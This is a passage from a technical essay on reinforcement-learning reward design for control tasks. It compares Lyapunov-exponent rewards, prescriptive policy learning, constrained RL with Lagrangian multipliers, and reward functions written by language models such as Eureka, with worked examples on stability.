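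For two 1 m links with equal weights at their ends, both rewards rank the upright position above the other equilibria. The positive exponents are about 8.4 and 3.5 doublings per second with both links upright, and the only positive exponent with one link upright is about 5.4. The largest exponent alone therefore probably failed because of the states between the equilibria, where Nguyen and colleagues found a clear ridge leading to the top for the sum and a much more irregular landscape for the largest exponent.

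### Targets that are not sensitive

A crane's load swings like the pendulum, but the operator wants it to hang still, in the least sensitive position, where SuPLE is zero. With a strong enough motor, the best policy under SuPLE would swing the load up and balance it above the crane. A robot arm meant to stop 45° from upright would have the same problem.

SuPLE gives no guidance on a linear plant. For example, the scalar plant next x = 2x + u doubles small errors wherever x is, so the reward is 1 per step in every state and all policies have the same return. Similarly, the motion of a cartpole on an ideal track doesn't depend on the cart's position, so SuPLE gives no reason to keep the cart in one place.

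Nguyen and colleagues accept that their reward can't encode arbitrary goals, and they say there is no theory yet of how large a region it draws the state from. They argue that stable points are of little interest because reaching them takes little or no control. But a crane load with low friction can swing for a long time before it comes to rest, and damping it is a real control problem.

With SuPLE, the designer doesn't specify a target, but the published algorithm uses the plant's equations and their derivatives. In principle, one could estimate the Lyapunov exponents from data instead. Anyone who has the equations can also solve for the upright equilibrium and compute a linear controller to balance the system there, so SuPLE mainly saves the work of designing the swing-up.

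### A reference for every step

In *prescriptive policy learning* (PPL), the designer describes the desired motion instead of scoring the outcome. Yang (2026) motivates this approach in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* by arguing that a reward reduces everything the designer knows to one number, and the learner then has to recover that knowledge from long, noisy runs. In PPL, the designer specifies a *key quantity* y(s), usually a velocity that the action affects directly, and a *reference* y*(s), the value it should have in state s.

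One of Yang's tasks is to fly through gaps in a row of barriers. The key quantity is the vehicle's vertical velocity. Its reference is the speed from which a gentle deceleration would stop the vehicle level with the next gap. This speed is 0.032 per step at a height difference of 0.02, 0.071 at 0.1, and the speed limit of 0.1 at 0.2 or more.

Each transition from s to s′ then gets a *principle coefficient*:

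δ = ½|y*(s) − y(s)|² − ½|y*(s) − y(s′)|².

This is positive if the action brought the key quantity closer to the reference, and it is largest if the action brought it exactly there. The reference stays fixed at its value in s for both terms. PPL then changes the policy's parameters in the average direction of

δ × ∇log π(a|s).

The update is REINFORCE with the return replaced by δ, so PPL's evaluation of an action doesn't depend on what happens after s′. Yang's implementation also subtracts a baseline for each state and limits updates with PPO's clipping.

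If the reference is constant, δ is the amount by which W = ½|y* − y|² falls in one step. Westenbroek and colleagues also judged actions by such a fall when they set γ to zero, while keeping the stage cost. But they chose W to be a control Lyapunov function, whereas with PPL the designer can use any reference they consider sensible.

### Three tasks

Yang trained ten seeds per method on the barriers, Lunar Lander and Reacher. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must come to rest on a pad. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must bring its fingertip to a target. The table gives final success rates, and its last column is for PPO with δ as its reward.

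| Task | PPL | Best method with the usual reward | PPO with δ as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers, moderate wind | 100.0% | 100.0% (PPO) | 99.0% |
| Barriers, strong wind | 100.0% | 99.8% (PPO) | 96.0% |
| Lunar Lander, no wind | 100.0% | 98.8% (PPO) | 0.1% |
| Lunar Lander, wind | 84.6% | 81.2% (PPO) | 0.0% |
| Reacher, standard | 99.2% | 98.7% (SAC) | 0.9% |
| Reacher, gravity | 99.3% | 37.9% (SAC) | 0.6% |
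| Reacher, gravity and disturbances | 95.2% | 9.8% (SAC) | 1.9% |

PPL's clearest advantage is how quickly it learns. On Lunar Lander without wind, it first reached 90% success after a median of about 20,000 steps across seeds, compared with 520,000 for PPO. The advantage is less clear on the barrier task. PPL needed a median of about 4,200 steps and PPO 10,000, but Yang first tested PPO at step 10,000, so PPO may have reached 90% well before that.

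With wind, PPL was still much faster than PPO on Lunar Lander, taking 29,000 steps against 790,000, but its final lead was only 3.4 percentage points. Its clearer advantage was consistency, with a standard deviation across seeds of 3 points against PPO's 26. Two of PPO's ten seeds never reached 90%. In about half of PPL's failures, time ran out before the lander touched the ground. Policies trained without wind landed in 72.5% of windy runs.

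The large gap on Reacher with gravity is harder to interpret. Holding an arm up against gravity takes constant torque, and the usual Reacher reward penalises squared torque, while PPL does not. PPL's control energy rose to 17.7 with gravity and disturbances, while that of SAC and PPO stayed below 2. The best policy under the usual reward may have been to let the arm sag, just as the plant settled at x = 0.4 to save control effort. Retraining SAC without the torque penalty would have shown how much of the gap comes from the reward.

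### Why the same number failed as a reward

In the last column, PPO received the same δ at every step and almost never landed or reached the target. Yang interprets the weaker results with δ as a reward to mean that controllers learn better from the principle through PPL. But PPO adds up future rewards, and the sum of the δ coefficients can have its maximum in the wrong place.

In the earlier mass-on-a-line example, position q becomes q + v and velocity v becomes v + a. Suppose the key quantity is v and its reference is −0.5q, a velocity towards the target that shrinks as the mass gets closer. A mass that starts at q = 2 with v = −1 and follows the reference comes to rest at the target, and its coefficients add up to 0.3. If it instead swings through the positions 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1 and back to 2, its coefficients are −0.5, 1, 1, −0.5, 1, 1, which total 3 per cycle. At γ = 0.99, the discounted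 total for swinging forever is about 50. The mass earns nothing for being at the target, but each swing creates a new velocity error that it is rewarded for correcting, and wider swings earn more.

PPL avoids this trap because it never adds up the coefficients. The failed control therefore shows that δ is a poor long-run reward, which is a narrower finding than that rewards teach badly. The same PPO with γ = 0 would be a fairer control, since it would do almost the same thing as PPL. (On Reacher, PPL also evaluates each joint separately.)

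Yang doesn't describe how the failed policies moved, so oscillation is only a plausible explanation. It fits the barrier task, where PPO with δ as its reward fired its thrusters in 115 of 116 steps, compared with 86 for PPL, and passed much closer to the edges of the gaps. PPO still succeeded there, perhaps because a collision ends the run and stops the reward. In Lunar Lander, the policy also had an incentive to stay in the air. After the first leg touched the ground, this version used the current velocity as the reference, so every later coefficient was zero or negative.

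### Is the reference a specification?

The reference specifies how fast the system should move in every state, which most rewards don't. It doesn't specify an action, and it can be wrong about the plant's details. For Lunar Lander, Yang computed the references from gravity, the engines' accelerations, and a survivable touchdown speed. Because there are three key quantities, the designer also has to decide what size of error in each is equally serious. Yang treated an error of 1 m/s in vertical speed as equivalent to 0.5 m/s in horizontal speed or 0.3 radians per second in rotation. These scales serve the same purpose as reward weights but have physical units.

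On the standard Reacher, the reference provided almost everything needed to solve the task. A controller with no learning, which applied a torque proportional to the gap between the joint's speed and its reference, succeeded in every run. Under gravity, it succeeded in only 69% of runs at its best gain, and 59% with added disturbances. In this case PPL learned the missing torque, which the designer hadn't specified, from experience.

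PPL's stability depends on the reference, and a bad reference creates a bad optimum much as a bad reward does. For the mass on a line with reference −kq, a perfect PPL policy sets the next velocity to exactly −kq. The mass converges for any k between 0 and 1. At k = 1 it oscillates forever, and at k = 1.2 the oscillation grows by almost 10% per step. The velocity matches its reference at every step in all three cases, so the coefficients don't show whether the mass will converge.

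### Limits instead of weights

In *constrained RL*, the designer replaces some of the weighted penalties in the reward with limits. Let J(π) be the policy's expected return and C(π) the expected total of some cost, such as energy. The problem is to maximise J(π) while keeping C(π) at or below a limit b. The *Lagrangian method* turns this into an ordinary RL problem by introducing a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and alternating between two updates:

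1. Improve the policy on J(π) − λC(π).
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + β(C(π) − b)), where β is a step size.

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that adjusts automatically, so the designer does not have to guess it. It rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. On the scalar plant next x = 2x + u, suppose the return penalises only u², and the undiscounted sum of x², starting from x = 1, must not exceed 1.1. At λ = 0, the best policy does nothing and the sum is infinite, so λ has to rise. The right value is about 2.24, which gives a gain of 1.70.

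Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used this method to train BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid robot, to walk using little energy. They first tried PPO with an energy penalty at nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights saved little energy, and high weights made the robot fall. With a limit of 60 J per 24-second run and a second limit on asymmetric steps, training met the energy limit and the robot stayed upright. They report that it used about 2.3 times less energy than with PPO. They print the update of λ with a minus sign, which would lower the multiplier when the robot uses too much energy, but their objective implies a plus sign.

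A fixed penalty with the final value of λ would give roughly the same objective, yet none of the nine fixed penalties worked. This may be because the multiplier starts at zero, so the robot can begin learning to walk before saving energy matters much, whereas a fixed weight discourages movement from the first step.

Some of the tuning has moved from the weight to the energy limit. Huang and colleagues tuned the limit by trying successive values, which took about four hours, and still set the weights of 12 reward terms by hand. The limit mainly applies to energy use over about a tenth of a second, because the formula discounts energy by a factor of 0.90 per step at 100 steps per second.

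Other projects on legged robots use constraints alongside rewards. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained seven robots, weighing from 11 to 135 kg, with three reward terms and 11 constraints. Between robots, they changed only one reward coefficient and a few constraint limits, mostly to suit the robot's size. They enforced the constraints with a penalty that rises steeply as a constrained quantity approaches its limit. They avoided the Lagrangian method because it is sensitive to its settings and often makes training unstable.

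Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero and specified the task entirely through constraints. Their six-legged, wheeled robot had to stand up from arbitrary poses. It didn't learn to do this with any of five hand-written rewards, though the team doesn't claim that no reward could work. The policy trained with constraints succeeded from all 19 poses they tried on the real robot. The pose constraints apply only at the last step of a run, so they don't require the robot to stay standing afterwards.

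Limits can also apply to single steps. *CaT* (2024) ends a training run at random when the robot breaks a limit, so the robot loses all its future rewards. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, extend this to a humanoid, with a small chance of ending the run once a joint reaches 70% of its limit. They set the acceleration limit 30 times as high for the legs as for the arms, because the legs have to react to the ground. On the real robot, their method made the upper body's commands change 2.5 times more slowly than those of a policy trained with smoothness rewards. Ending the run deters the robot only if it expects positive rewards to come. If it expects negative ones, ending the run lets it avoid them, as it did for the robot that fell on purpose.

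### Why a limit on expected cost does not imply stability

The limit of 1.1 on the scalar plant guaranteed convergence because an undiscounted, infinite sum of x² is finite only if x tends to zero. Limits used in practice are weaker because they discount the cost, average it, or count it only until the run ends.

Suppose a constraint limits the discounted sum of x² to 125, and the plant is next x = 1.001x + 0.001u, with 1,000 steps per second and γ = 0.99. If x starts at 1 and u stays at 0, the sum is just under 125, so the controller satisfies the limit even though x grows 2.7-fold every second. A tighter limit would rule this out, but the designer would have to know how tight to make it, which depends on γ and on where x starts.

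A limit on an average still allows other failures. If the mean of x² has to be below 0.01, x can stay at 0.09 forever. It can also be almost zero in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and stuck at 9 in the remaining one. Kim's team set a limit of 0.025 on how often the robot's body could be too low or too tilted. That is reasonable for walking over rubble, but it doesn't require the body to return to its proper position each time.

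*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* makes a related distinction between a limit on expected total cost and a limit at every step. The first is weaker and doesn't by itself guarantee that a trajectory stays inside a safe set. Even a trajectory that stays inside the set may move around without converging. A designer could require a Lyapunov function to decrease, as the Lyapunov actor-critic does, but that method's weaknesses then apply.

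A policy may also break limits while it is still learning. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) compares learning methods on a simulated reward landscape, where both ordinary and constrained RL kept breaking limits, possibly while exploring. Its method shifts weight from the main reward to the penalties as the robot approaches a limit. A real quadruped learned to walk this way within an hour without falling, which is good evidence that the method works on that robot but does not prove stability.

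### Rewards written by language models

The proposals so far reduce how much of the reward the designer has to write, but a language model can write it instead. In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, which gave GPT-4 a simulator's code and a task description and had it write several candidate reward functions. Eureka trained a policy on each, gave GPT-4 the training statistics, and prompted it for better candidates. A person still had to supply the measure of success used to rank the policies.

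This automates the trial and error of reward engineering, but the resulting reward can fail in the same ways as a hand-written one. For example, a language model could easily propose the cost x² + u², which would look right to most engineers, but in a fast control loop with γ = 0.99, the optimal policy for this cost can be unstable. The instability can't be seen in the reward's code, and ranking candidates by short test runs may also miss it, because a slowly diverging controller can score better than one that stays close to the target.

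More recent papers pay more attention to checking generated rewards. *RHyVE* (2026) treats them as hypotheses that need verification. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), which covers coordination between several learners, warns that language models can write rewards that sound plausible but are wrong or unsafe. It suggests having a second model or a formal verifier check the rewards, requiring human approval, or restricting the model to safe templates. In control, Yang mentions that a language model can suggest suitable principles for two standard tasks, Mountain Car and the acrobot, but gives no results for them.

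Templates suit stabilisation because control theory already provides some. For a known linear plant that some controller can stabilise, a template could require a quadratic cost with no discounting and a positive weight on every error and every input. The language model would choose only the weights, and by Kalman's theorem the optimal controller would stabilise the plant for any such choice. Training would still have to produce a controller close enough to the optimal one to stabilise the plant.
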